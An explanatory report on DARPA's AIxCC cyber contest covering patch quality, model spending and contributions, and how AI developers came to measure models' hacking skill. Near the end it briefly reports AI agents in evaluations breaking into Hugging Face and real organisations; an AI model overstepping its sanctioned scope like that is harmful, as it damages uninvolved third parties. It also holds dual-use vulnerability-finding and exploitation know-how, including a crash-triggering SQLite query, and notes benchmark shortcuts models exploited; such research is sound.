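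Team Atlanta links Theori's low accuracy, 44% across all submissions, to its decision to submit patches for vulnerabilities it had not proved. That can only partly explain it, because Theori also had the lowest accuracy for PoVs, at 62%. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's bad submissions came mostly in bursts on a few tasks, and suspect that it generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points, apparently for a similar reason. Because the multiplier applied to each task separately, the bursts did not lower scores on other tasks. Theori lost about 7% of its points, less than the roughly 10% that Team Atlanta estimated by applying the formula to the overall accuracy rate.

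The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which team had the best techniques. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for PoVs, more than any team except Team Atlanta, but finished sixth because of one software fault. The gap between second and third was smaller than the 12 points a system could earn by quickly proving and repairing a single vulnerability. The organisers had no particular reason to put the large Wireshark scan in the third phase, and if it had come in the seventh, Trail of Bits and Theori might have scored for several more days. Each system ran only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary in a second run.

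Stability matters in practice, since even a very capable system is of little use to a maintainer if it fills its disk on the third day. But engineers can fix a disk problem in an afternoon once they know about it, whereas a system that can't trigger a difficult vulnerability needs a better method or model.

### How often the patches were right

Across all seven teams, 99 of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy (49%) were good, compared with 84% of PoVs. A system can confirm a PoV by running it, but no test can show for certain whether a patch is correct.

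Accuracy rates for individual teams ranged from 23% to 100%, but they are an imperfect measure of patch quality. Redundant patches counted as inaccurate, so many of the 46 rejected patches from the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain may have been repeats rather than mistakes. Failed functional tests did not count, so a team could have a high accuracy rate and still send maintainers patches that broke something.

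Shellphish's perfect rate is based on 11 patches. Its system waited a long time before submitting and fuzzed the patched programs, which probably removed some bad patches. Zhang and colleagues hesitate to attribute the rate entirely to these precautions, partly because the vulnerabilities the system happened to patch may also have affected it. Team Atlanta accepted a rate of 84% and produced almost three times as many good patches, and its inaccurate submissions lowered its score by only 0.4 points in total. Team Atlanta's approach was clearly better under the contest's rules, but a volunteer with little time to review patches might prefer Shellphish's.

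Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how patches go wrong. After the contest, they ran two patch-writing programs, one of them part of Atlantis, on the same vulnerabilities. People reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and found mistakes in 20 of 53 from one program and 26 of 57 from the other. The finalists' complete systems mostly did better but made the same sorts of mistake.

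Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For an infinite loop, for instance, the systems often capped the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. The patched code no longer hangs, but it may now stop before it finishes processing a large, valid file.

Some patches repaired only part of a flaw. Mongoose, a web server library, compiles from one large file that combines many smaller ones. Markers in the large file make the sanitizer report the names of the smaller files, so the patching programs edited those and overlooked the file that the compiler uses. In PDFBox, one patch tightened an XML reader's settings but missed one that mattered for security.

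**Some patches change what the program does.** Examples include the wrong colours in libavif and the rewritten links in an archive library. Zhang and colleagues list several more in Wireshark, where the functional tests did not cover the altered behaviour.

Some patches introduced new mistakes. One for shadowsocks-libev inserted a statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable. Another, for the Linux service manager systemd, deleted a call that releases memory. This stopped the program from releasing the same memory twice but caused a memory leak.

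Some patches for Wireshark were wrong because the systems lacked domain knowledge. Network packets often include their own length, which an attacker can falsify. These patches used that length where they should have used one that the program had already verified. Choosing correctly requires knowing which value comes from the packet and which from Wireshark, and the crash report doesn't make that clear.

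Further PoVs and fuzzing can expose partial repairs and new crashes, but not a patched program that runs smoothly and gives the wrong answer.

### What no system found or repaired

Nine planted vulnerabilities escaped every system. At least six of them appear to fall into two groups, in curl and PDFBox.

The two flaws in curl, one in an invented protocol and one that needed encrypted input, required exact calculation. Zhang and colleagues report that models repeatedly made up wrong intermediate values, and suggest giving the models tools to check each step.

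In PDFBox, easy bugs hid harder ones. Six of the planted flaws made the same harness hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer found the easiest hang, it kept triggering it and rarely got further. A system could have patched that flaw in its own copy of the program and continued searching, but none tried. Hangs also produce similar crash reports, so a system could not easily tell whether it had found one flaw or several.

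Many systems also missed vulnerabilities they were capable of finding. The integer overflow in dav1d shows up only with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but most systems used AddressSanitizer, and only Trail of Bits' system proved it. One flaw in systemd crashed the program on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times by default, but some systems tested theirs only once and discarded a correct PoV when the program didn't crash. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev as one.

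The finalists failed to repair 20 of the 63 vulnerabilities. These included all seven in POI, even though several teams had triggered them. Another four were in PDFBox, where no system had produced a proof of vulnerability, which most systems needed before starting on a patch.

These 11 failures are hard to reconcile with DARPA's statement that the finalists had similar success rates in C and Java. The systems repaired at most 12 of the 23 vulnerabilities planted in Java (52%), so they must have repaired at least 31 of the 40 in C (78%).

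Infinite loops were the most common type of flaw that nobody managed to repair. When a program hangs, the fuzzer eventually stops it, and the crash report shows only what the program was doing at that moment. Patching agents rely heavily on this report to find the cause, but for a hang it contains little useful information. Another unrepaired flaw was a search pattern that takes an enormous amount of time on certain text. To repair it, an agent has to reason about the worst possible input, and Zhang and colleagues think a specialised tool would do this more reliably than a model.

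The difficulty of the repair mattered less in some failures. Nine of the 20 could be repaired by at least one of the two patch-writing programs that Zhang and colleagues tested afterwards. One was a Wireshark flaw that a patching agent in Atlantis could repair given enough time. During the contest, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each vulnerability so that it could keep up with dozens of others, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

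## How much did the developers' models contribute?

Language models wrote the patches in all seven finalists' systems. Patches, and the bundles that contained them, earned about two-thirds of the points in the final. The models contributed less to finding vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer without any language model, and it found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The finalists together found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed.

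### What the companies gave

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams, according to DARPA. For the semifinal, each had given every team $5,000 in credits. DARPA (2025) first listed Microsoft as a fourth donor, of $5,000 per team, and later specified in its announcement of the results that these credits were for Azure.

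These gifts were for development and were separate from the $50,000 that each team could spend on models in the scored round. Under DARPA's rules, each round had a separate budget and the organisers supplied the access keys. The rules state that the organisers paid for Azure, but not who paid for the models.

According to Axios and to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave more than $1 million. That figure is probably the total rather than each company's share, since three gifts of $350,000 add up to $1.05 million.

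The companies also gave technical support. In a post for competitors, Google (2024) described a crude way to repair a vulnerability when the commit that introduced it is known. The system undoes different parts of the commit until the vulnerability disappears and the project's tests still pass. Google warned that this would probably fail on more complicated repairs, and proposed using language models for those. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, predicted on AIxCC's *Anthropic* page that within a few years models would "unlock vulnerability discovery" in ways never possible before.

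### Where the money went

The spending figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column comes from Carney's slides. Anthropic developed the models named Claude, and OpenAI developed the others.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Models used most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $20,000 | $6,600 | $2,800 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 |
| Trail of Bits | $20,600 | $600 | none | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
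| Theori | $3,100 | $8,200 | $200 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | $7,500 | $3,100 | $1,600 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Shellphish | $2,600 | $400 | none | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $700 | $400 | none | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Lacrosse | $300 | $400 | under $100 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |

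Anthropic received about 69% of the money, OpenAI 25% and Google 6%. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accounted for about three-quarters of Anthropic's income from the round, so its lead mostly reflects the choices of two teams. Spending is also a poor measure of use, because prices differ. About two-thirds of Team Atlanta's spending on models went to Anthropic, but the three models Carney ranked as the team's most used, presumably by number of requests, were all OpenAI's. The seven systems sent 1.9 million requests in total, which cost about four cents each on average.

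Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this doesn't show that the models caused the higher scores, because systems that crashed also stopped spending. 42-b3yond-6ug was the clearest exception. It spent $1,100 on models and proved 41 vulnerabilities, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400.

The finalists hardly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two teams tuned such models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that tuning was costly and uncertain and that training data was hard to get, while prompting a commercial model was more predictable. The budgets probably also discouraged teams from using open-weight models. A team had to pay to run its own models from the same Azure budget as its fuzzing, while most teams left most of their budget for commercial models unspent. The contest is therefore little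 help to a maintainer who wants to know how well a free model would do.

### What fuzzing found without models

Zhang and colleagues tested simple methods on each planted vulnerability to gauge the models' contribution. The most direct way would have been to remove the models from each system and run it again, but they considered this too expensive for seven large systems that had little in common.

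To see what could be found without models, the researchers ran the basic fuzzer from Atlantis on the harnesses that could reach a planted vulnerability. Each harness had 16 processor cores for up to six hours. The researchers repeated this three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it. The whole test used 8,906 processor-hours.

| Planted vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
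|---|---|---|---|
| Found by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by fuzzing alone but found by a finalist | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

Fuzzing alone found 75% of the vulnerabilities in C and 17% of those in Java. The C figure is high partly because the organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev easy to trigger. These three projects contained more than half of the C vulnerabilities, and the organisers mainly wanted to use them to test patching and the recognition of duplicates.

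The Java programs were harder to fuzz because many of them accept only highly structured input, such as XML. Many of the planted flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly, and OSS-Fuzz had poorer starting inputs for these projects. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes the same difficulty, which extra computing power did not solve. The team therefore combined Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, with model agents that focused on dangerous calls, such as those that run an operating system command or query a database.

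The test conditions favoured the fuzzer. The researchers ran it in isolation on harnesses they had selected for it, whereas a system in the contest had to choose among harnesses, share its machines among several tasks and avoid filling its disks. But the fuzzer might have found more than 34 with longer runs or better starting inputs.

Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to models, since few teams had made other major improvements to their fuzzing. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain combined fairly basic fuzzing with models, and all three found several of the harder flaws. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. BugBuster, also among the six, had several improvements that did not involve models.

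### Where models made the difference

Fifteen of the 22 vulnerabilities were in delta scans, although delta scans contained fewer than half of the planted flaws. In a delta scan, a model could read the changed code, recognise a mistake and write an input aimed at it. Atlantis and BugBuster also had fuzzers that steered towards chosen code, but every delta-scan vulnerability they found was also found by at least one system without such a fuzzer. The advantage in delta scans therefore probably came from the models reading the code.

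Two of the delta-scan examples were in curl and involved function pointers. With a function pointer, the program selects which function to call while running, so the line that makes the call doesn't name the function. This makes it hard to trace a route to the faulty code, but the systems managed it.

Models also helped with strict input formats. Triggering one flaw in PDFBox required a PDF file with an embedded form, and triggering one in POI required a valid Excel spreadsheet.

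Other flaws could be triggered only by inputs that met certain logical conditions. In two of the flaws planted in Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, the program cleaned up a file path before decoding it. An attacker could hide the instruction to leave the intended folder until the path was decoded, using URL encoding for one flaw and unusual Unicode characters for the other. A fuzzer gets little feedback when it is close to such an input, but a model that identifies the order of the steps can construct one.

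Models failed when an input depended on many exact calculations, as with the two curl flaws that no system found. One required text encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, and then encoded as Base64. An error in one step carried over into every later step.

### How well simple agents wrote patches

The finalists had no good substitute for models in writing patches. Google's method of undoing parts of a commit could work only when the system knew which change had caused the vulnerability, and it might remove a feature that the organisers' tests checked.

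After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested two patch-writing programs that show how far a model could get with little engineering around it. One was MultiRetrieval, a small part of Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the finalists could also have used. The model's training data ended in October 2024, before the final, so the planted flaws are unlikely to be in it.

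Each agent received the organisers' PoV and the crash report for every vulnerability. It could write up to three patches in each of three runs. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed the usual automatic checks.

| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Judged correct by experts | Wrong share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 | 38% |

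MultiRetrieval did better than Claude Code on the automatic checks, but Claude Code did better in the expert review. The models cost $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code, but the review was more expensive because a person needed about a week to check each agent's patches.

Together, the two agents correctly repaired 36 vulnerabilities. Most of these were simple: the crash report pointed to the cause, and the repair was familiar, such as adding a missing length check. The finalists repaired 16 others that neither agent could. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate finalists tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review failed attempts. This suggests that the engineering around the models improved the patches, though the study did not test these measures separately.

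Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three. If they are right, most teams lost more through unreliable software than they gained by using models in sophisticated ways. But such a system would still have needed a model to write its patches.

### Theori and Trail of Bits

Theori said RoboDuck was the only finalist system with a complete process for writing PoVs without fuzzing or symbolic execution. RoboDuck still needed a debugger to examine programs and had to run each input to confirm that it caused a crash, so Theori's claim doesn't mean the system would have done equally well without conventional tools.

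Trail of Bits used models only where conventional tools fell short, but it still spent almost twice as much on them as Theori did. The two teams used models for different tasks.

The scores for PoVs partly support both approaches. Theori earned 31.6 points for PoVs in Java, more than any other team, while Trail of Bits earned 21.3. In C, Trail of Bits earned 31.0 points and Theori 22.7. BugBuster, which searched mainly by fuzzing, earned 49.1 in C, close to Team Atlanta's 52.6. These results match the laboratory test, in which fuzzing did well in C and badly in Java. However, much of BugBuster's lead in C over Trail of Bits and Theori may be due to stability, because many of the easier C vulnerabilities came in the later phases, after those two had stalled.

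### Newer models on the same vulnerabilities

In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech gave the same 63 vulnerabilities to five models current in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model ran in one or more of four coding agents at default settings, for a total of ten combinations. The agent received the PoV and the crash report and had three attempts at each repair. The researchers reviewed all 630 results by hand.

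The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. Of the patches that passed the tests, about 20% were wrong for the best combinations and about 40% for the weakest, compared with 38% in the earlier test.

The improvement may be larger than these figures show, because the earlier test counted a repair if any of three runs succeeded, while each newer agent had only one run. But a single run leaves more to chance, and the newer models may have been trained on material about the contest. Team Atlanta does not describe checking for this, although the organisers had not yet released all the tasks.

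The seven finalists together had repaired 43 vulnerabilities, slightly fewer than the best agents in 2026. But those agents had an easier job because they started with a PoV for every flaw, including the nine that no finalist had found, and did not have to divide their time among dozens of tasks.

The reviewers classified 145 wrong patches. The most common fault, found in 55, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly checked for a missing value but then made the function exit early, skipping work it still had to do. Another 38 patches hid the symptom, such as by enlarging a block of memory without correcting the miscalculation that made it overflow. In the logging library Log4j, many agents tried to limit a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when they should have disabled it.

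The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than 4.5, while switching agents usually changed the result by only a few patches. Microsoft's Copilot, which can run models from several companies, often did better than a company's own agent running the same model.

The surrounding software mattered more in 2024. In a semifinal task on Nginx, Team Atlanta ran the coding agent Aider 20 times, and only five of its patches compiled. When the team gave the model two missing type definitions, 18 of 20 compiled. The agents of 2026 could explore the code and look up such definitions themselves, which may be why the choice of agent now makes less difference.

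Using several agents still helped a little. Team Atlanta had GPT-5.3 Codex choose among the agents' patches that had passed the automatic checks, without telling it which the reviewers had approved. Its selections were at least as good as the best single agent's, and usually better on the vulnerabilities where some candidates were wrong. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more did not consistently help.

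*Prism* (2026) offers some evidence that the design of a patching program still matters. Prism, which uses several teams of agents, fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the contest (84%), a rate 27 to 70 percentage points higher than those of the programs it was compared with. It also fixed 13 of 21 vulnerabilities where the crash report did not include the place to repair. The comparison supports the design only if the other programs used equally capable models. Prism's 84% is not directly comparable with Team Atlanta's 71%, because the sets of vulnerabilities differ.

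Zhang and colleagues expect that better models will allow simpler systems. They point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, as a sign of how quickly the models' security skills are improving. But they still see a need for conventional tools, because models make things up and give different answers from one run to the next. Team Atlanta's test doesn't show how much fuzzing newer models still need to find vulnerabilities, because the team gave the agents every PoV.

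## Did the contest lead developers to measure hacking skill?

OpenAI tested a model's hacking skill before AIxCC existed, so the contest can't have given AI developers the idea. It may still have led them to measure the search for vulnerabilities more closely or differently, by treating it as useful to both defenders and attackers. The clearest documented link is one sentence by a Google team about why it chose a particular program to test. Most of the other evidence better fits another explanation, that developers measured hacking skill because their models were improving at it and because they had promised the White House they would.

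### Tests before August 2023

OpenAI hired outside security experts to test whether GPT-4 could help someone discover, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. It released the model in March 2023, five months before the contest's launch. The results are in the *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks in its technical report (OpenAI, 2023). GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for the model to take in at once, but it did poorly at building exploits. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities.

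The card describes these findings without giving a score, so they would have been of little use for comparing GPT-4 with its successor. It applies the term "dual-use" to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, while its cybersecurity section simply lists writing phishing emails alongside work a defender might do, such as reading audit logs.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program* offered $1 million, partly to develop methods for "quantifying the cybersecurity capabilities of AI models". The *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) are dated 1 June, ten weeks before the White House announced AIxCC. Suggested projects included identifying security issues in source code and patching vulnerabilities automatically, which were also the contest's main tasks. OpenAI wanted the measurements in order to make models more effective for defenders, and it would not fund offensive projects.

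A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications. The recipients included MIT researchers testing model agents on Capture the Flag problems and a Boston University group that wanted to make models better at detecting and fixing vulnerabilities. The post doesn't mention AIxCC, although OpenAI was one of the contest's partners and the semifinal was seven weeks away.

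### The first safety policies

Three developers published their first safety policies within ten months of the contest's launch. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of skill at which a developer promises stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September, six weeks after the contest launched. It focuses on catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, is also about catastrophic risks and includes cybersecurity as a category. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024 and includes thresholds for cyberattacks.

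Anthropic was testing models against a cyber threshold by March 2024, when it released Claude 3. That was five months before any AIxCC system competed. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, notes that the Claude 3 model card has separate evaluations for autonomous replication, biology and cyber. Each had its own boundary for ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic applies stricter safeguards.

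The policies came soon enough after the launch that the contest could have influenced them, but the July 2023 commitments, in which all three companies had promised such tests, are a more likely influence. None of the three is known to have publicly credited AIxCC for its thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the first version two months after the semifinal, refers to lessons from the past year. These could include lessons from the semifinal, but there is no documented link.

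### Naptime

Google's testing has a documented connection to the contest, though it began at about the same time. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, report that the team had been building Naptime, a tool for model-assisted research, "since mid 2023". They hoped that models could find bugs that fuzzing cannot.

In June 2024 they published Naptime's results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Meta had released earlier that year. In these tests, a model receives the source code of a small, artificially generated program. It has to write an input that crashes the program or, in the buffer overflow tests, makes it print a score that normal use could never produce. Meta had found that no model did very well and that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

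Glazunov and Brand thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically difficult. Its prompt contained the whole source file and asked for a single string in reply, with no reasoning allowed, whereas a human researcher forms a guess, tries it and revises it. Naptime therefore gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. When the model reported success, a separate program checked whether the crash had really happened. The model could take 16 steps in each attempt, and the researchers ran up to 20 independent attempts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

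| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Both memory corruption rows use a version of the test to which Google had added AddressSanitizer. The last row corrects for a fault the researchers noticed afterwards. Some of the generated programs stopped with an error on any character they could not decode, so a model could pass by sending almost any stray character. Without that shortcut, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

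The tools helped only models good enough to use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the buffer overflow tests after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. A developer that had relied on Meta's prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand warned that tests of this kind could cause people to overlook a breakthrough. But they thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work.

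Meta built the tests because of the dual-use argument. Its researchers, whom Glazunov and Brand quote, wrote that progress in exploiting vulnerabilities offers "both safe and unsafe uses" and that monitoring it was therefore crucial. Meta had signed the July 2023 commitments but was not one of the four companies that supported AIxCC. It reached the same view of hacking skill, and published a test based on it, before the semifinal.

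### Big Sleep and SQLite

Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, and in autumn 2024 it found a real vulnerability in SQLite. Team Atlanta's Atlantis had already found a SQLite bug in August, during the AIxCC semifinal. That bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a pointer that points nowhere and usually just crashes. According to the team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, they had not known that SQLite would be one of the projects.

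Google Project Zero (2024) wrote that this discovery "inspired" it to test Big Sleep on SQLite, to see whether the tool could find something more serious there. The contest therefore influenced Google's choice of target. By then, Google had been working on the tool for about a year and was measuring its progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities.

Big Sleep used variant analysis, which means searching for unfixed bugs similar to one already fixed. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite and discarded the trivial ones. They gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a change's description and code and asked it to look for related problems in the current version.

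The flaw it found involves a special value. SQLite refers to a table's columns by number but uses −1 for a row's own identifier. One function, which handles a table of generated number series, did not allow for this. It subtracted 1, got −2, and used that as a position in an array of seven entries, so it wrote to memory in front of the array. A one-line query is enough to trigger the mistake:

```sql
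SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The agent arrived at this query partly by accident. Its first test failed because it needed an extension that was not installed, so the agent looked for a built-in table to use instead and chose `generate_series`. The new query crashed the program, but through a slightly different bug from the one the agent was pursuing. The agent explained the cause precisely only after the crash. It passed because the test looked for a crash, and it might have failed if it had been graded on its first explanation.

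The crash was a failed assertion, a check that developers build into test versions of a program. Release versions lack the check, so the stray write would instead damage a pointer that SQLite was about to use. The human researchers concluded that an attacker could probably exploit this, but the agent could succeed without doing so. The researchers reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

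Google Project Zero believed Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The word "exploitable" matters because Atlantis had found its own SQLite bug two months earlier. The researchers also ran AFL on SQLite for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw, although AFL is poorly suited to text formats like database queries. OSS-Fuzz had missed it because its harness did not include the relevant extension. The team still thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

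### A crash as proof

AIxCC, Meta and Google all accepted a crash, or a sanitizer's error report, as proof of success. So does CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025. It contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects covered by OSS-Fuzz. A model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes that code but not the repaired version. Anthropic and other developers have since reported scores on it.

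This resemblance is poor evidence that AIxCC influenced the other tests. Fuzzers had relied on crashes to detect bugs for years, including in OSS-Fuzz, which both AIxCC's final and CyberGym drew on. Meta and Google had also published their tests before any AIxCC system competed.

Some researchers built tests directly from the contest's tasks. One group used the semifinal's Nginx project to compare how well eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could automatically exploit vulnerabilities, letting each model revise its attempts. The Prism study and Team Atlanta's 2026 comparison of coding agents used the contest's vulnerabilities to test patching. These tests make it easier to compare developers' models, but no developer is known to use the contest's tasks to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

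A crash is convenient proof that a model has found a flaw, because a program can check it and no one has to judge an explanation that may be plausible but vague. To cause a crash, the model has to understand the code well enough to write an exact input that reaches the mistake. But Meta's tests show that a trivial crash can earn full credit, and many serious flaws, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password, never cause a crash.

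In the Capture the Flag tasks that researchers use to test models, each task hides a short text, the flag, which the player can normally obtain only by breaking in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from professional competitions. A captured flag is better evidence of attacking skill than a crash is, but the task is usually much smaller than a real codebase, and the player knows there is something to find. Glazunov and Brand argue that choosing where to look is a large part of security research and that isolated challenges leave it out.

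In a simulated network attack, testers set up several connected computers and give the model a goal, such as stealing a file from the last one. The model may have to steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and recover from failed steps. It can often do this by exploiting known weaknesses, so it may succeed without finding a new one.

| Test | What the model or system receives | What counts as success | What remains untested |
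|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC full scan | A whole codebase with harnesses | A crash, a correct patch, or both | Control over a computer |
| CyberGym | Old code and a description of the flaw | A crash in the old version only | Choosing where to look, and exploitation |
| Capture the Flag | A small program or service | The hidden text | Searching a large codebase |
| Simulated network attack | A way into the network and a goal | Reaching the goal | Often, finding unknown flaws |

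A high score on one of these tests therefore doesn't imply a high score on another. A model might crash hundreds of programs but be unable to use a crash to take control of a computer, or it might move skilfully through a network but be unable to find a new flaw in curl.

### Scoring a system and scoring a model

AIxCC scored complete systems, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model can do, which is hard to work out from the final's results. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the three most used models in four teams' systems, and those teams scored between 105 and 219 points. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of the contest, could not separate the effect of ability on the scores from the effects of outages and strategy. Carney said in DARPA's podcast that the scoreboard did not accurately represent the systems' potential or even their current capability.

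Project Zero's experiment was closer to what a developer needs. Project Zero gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo the same tools and the same buffer overflow tests. After 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. Only the model changed, so the difference in scores can be attributed to the model. In AIxCC, the teams had the same tasks, but their models, tools and software reliability all varied.

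The two kinds of score are also evidence of different dangers. Testing a model with a few standard tools gives a rough estimate of what an attacker with little expertise could achieve, though the estimate can be far too low if the test is as restrictive as Meta's was. The results of a system that specialists have spent two years building better indicate what a government's hackers could do with the same model. The contest produced a lot of public evidence of this second kind, which is rare.

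The finalists' results don't show a developer how much danger its model adds, because plain fuzzing could find more than half of the planted vulnerabilities, and attackers have fuzzers too. To measure what a new model contributes, the developer would have to run the same system with that model, with an older model, and with no model.

### "High" and "Critical"

In later reports, OpenAI tied its growing concern to its own models' scores. GPT-5 scored 27% on a Capture the Flag test in August 2025, the month DARPA announced the winners of AIxCC. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework.

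OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as "High" if it can either develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High at launch, a precaution the company explained in *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

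The level above is "Critical". OpenAI says a model can reach this level by finding and developing working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

Neither of OpenAI's definitions closely resembles AIxCC's scoring. DARPA awarded the most points for patches, but OpenAI's definitions don't mention repair. Both refer to working exploits, which earned no points in the contest. A developer that had based its idea of hacking skill on AIxCC would probably have written a threshold about finding flaws in large codebases, and might also have asked whether the model could repair them. OpenAI was still using definitions centred on attack a year after the contest ended.

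The jump from 27% to 76% in three months also shows how quickly a test can become too easy for models. GPT-4 Turbo, given proper tools, got full marks on Meta's buffer overflow tests within months of their release. When several models score close to 100%, the test can no longer show which is more dangerous. Glazunov and Brand had already asked for harder and more realistic tests in 2024.

Realistic tests carry their own risks. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the testing organisation METR (2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity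 tests* (2026).

### Cause, reinforcement or coincidence

AIxCC did not cause developers to start measuring hacking skill, because OpenAI had tested GPT-4 and was paying for better measurements before the contest launched. The contest could still have caused the closer measurement that came later, but Meta's tests count against this. Meta was outside the contest, yet it used the same reasoning and a similar method at about the same time as the contest's partners. The July 2023 commitments, which Meta had also signed, could explain both Meta's tests and the partners' tests.

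The contest did reinforce Google's testing by influencing which software it examined. After a competitor found a flaw in SQLite, Google chose SQLite for Big Sleep's first extensive trial on real software, and that trial produced the result that made the project known. Google already had the tool and the method and had already decided to measure hacking skill, so it might well have had a similar success with another program a few months later.

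Public evidence shows that AI developers were setting safety thresholds during the same period as the contest, but not that the contest influenced them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists whose advice the company may consider when assessing risks such as cyberattacks: its own researchers, academics, independent experts, industry bodies, and government agencies in the United States and Europe. DARPA is a US government agency, but the list is too general to connect the contest with any particular decision.

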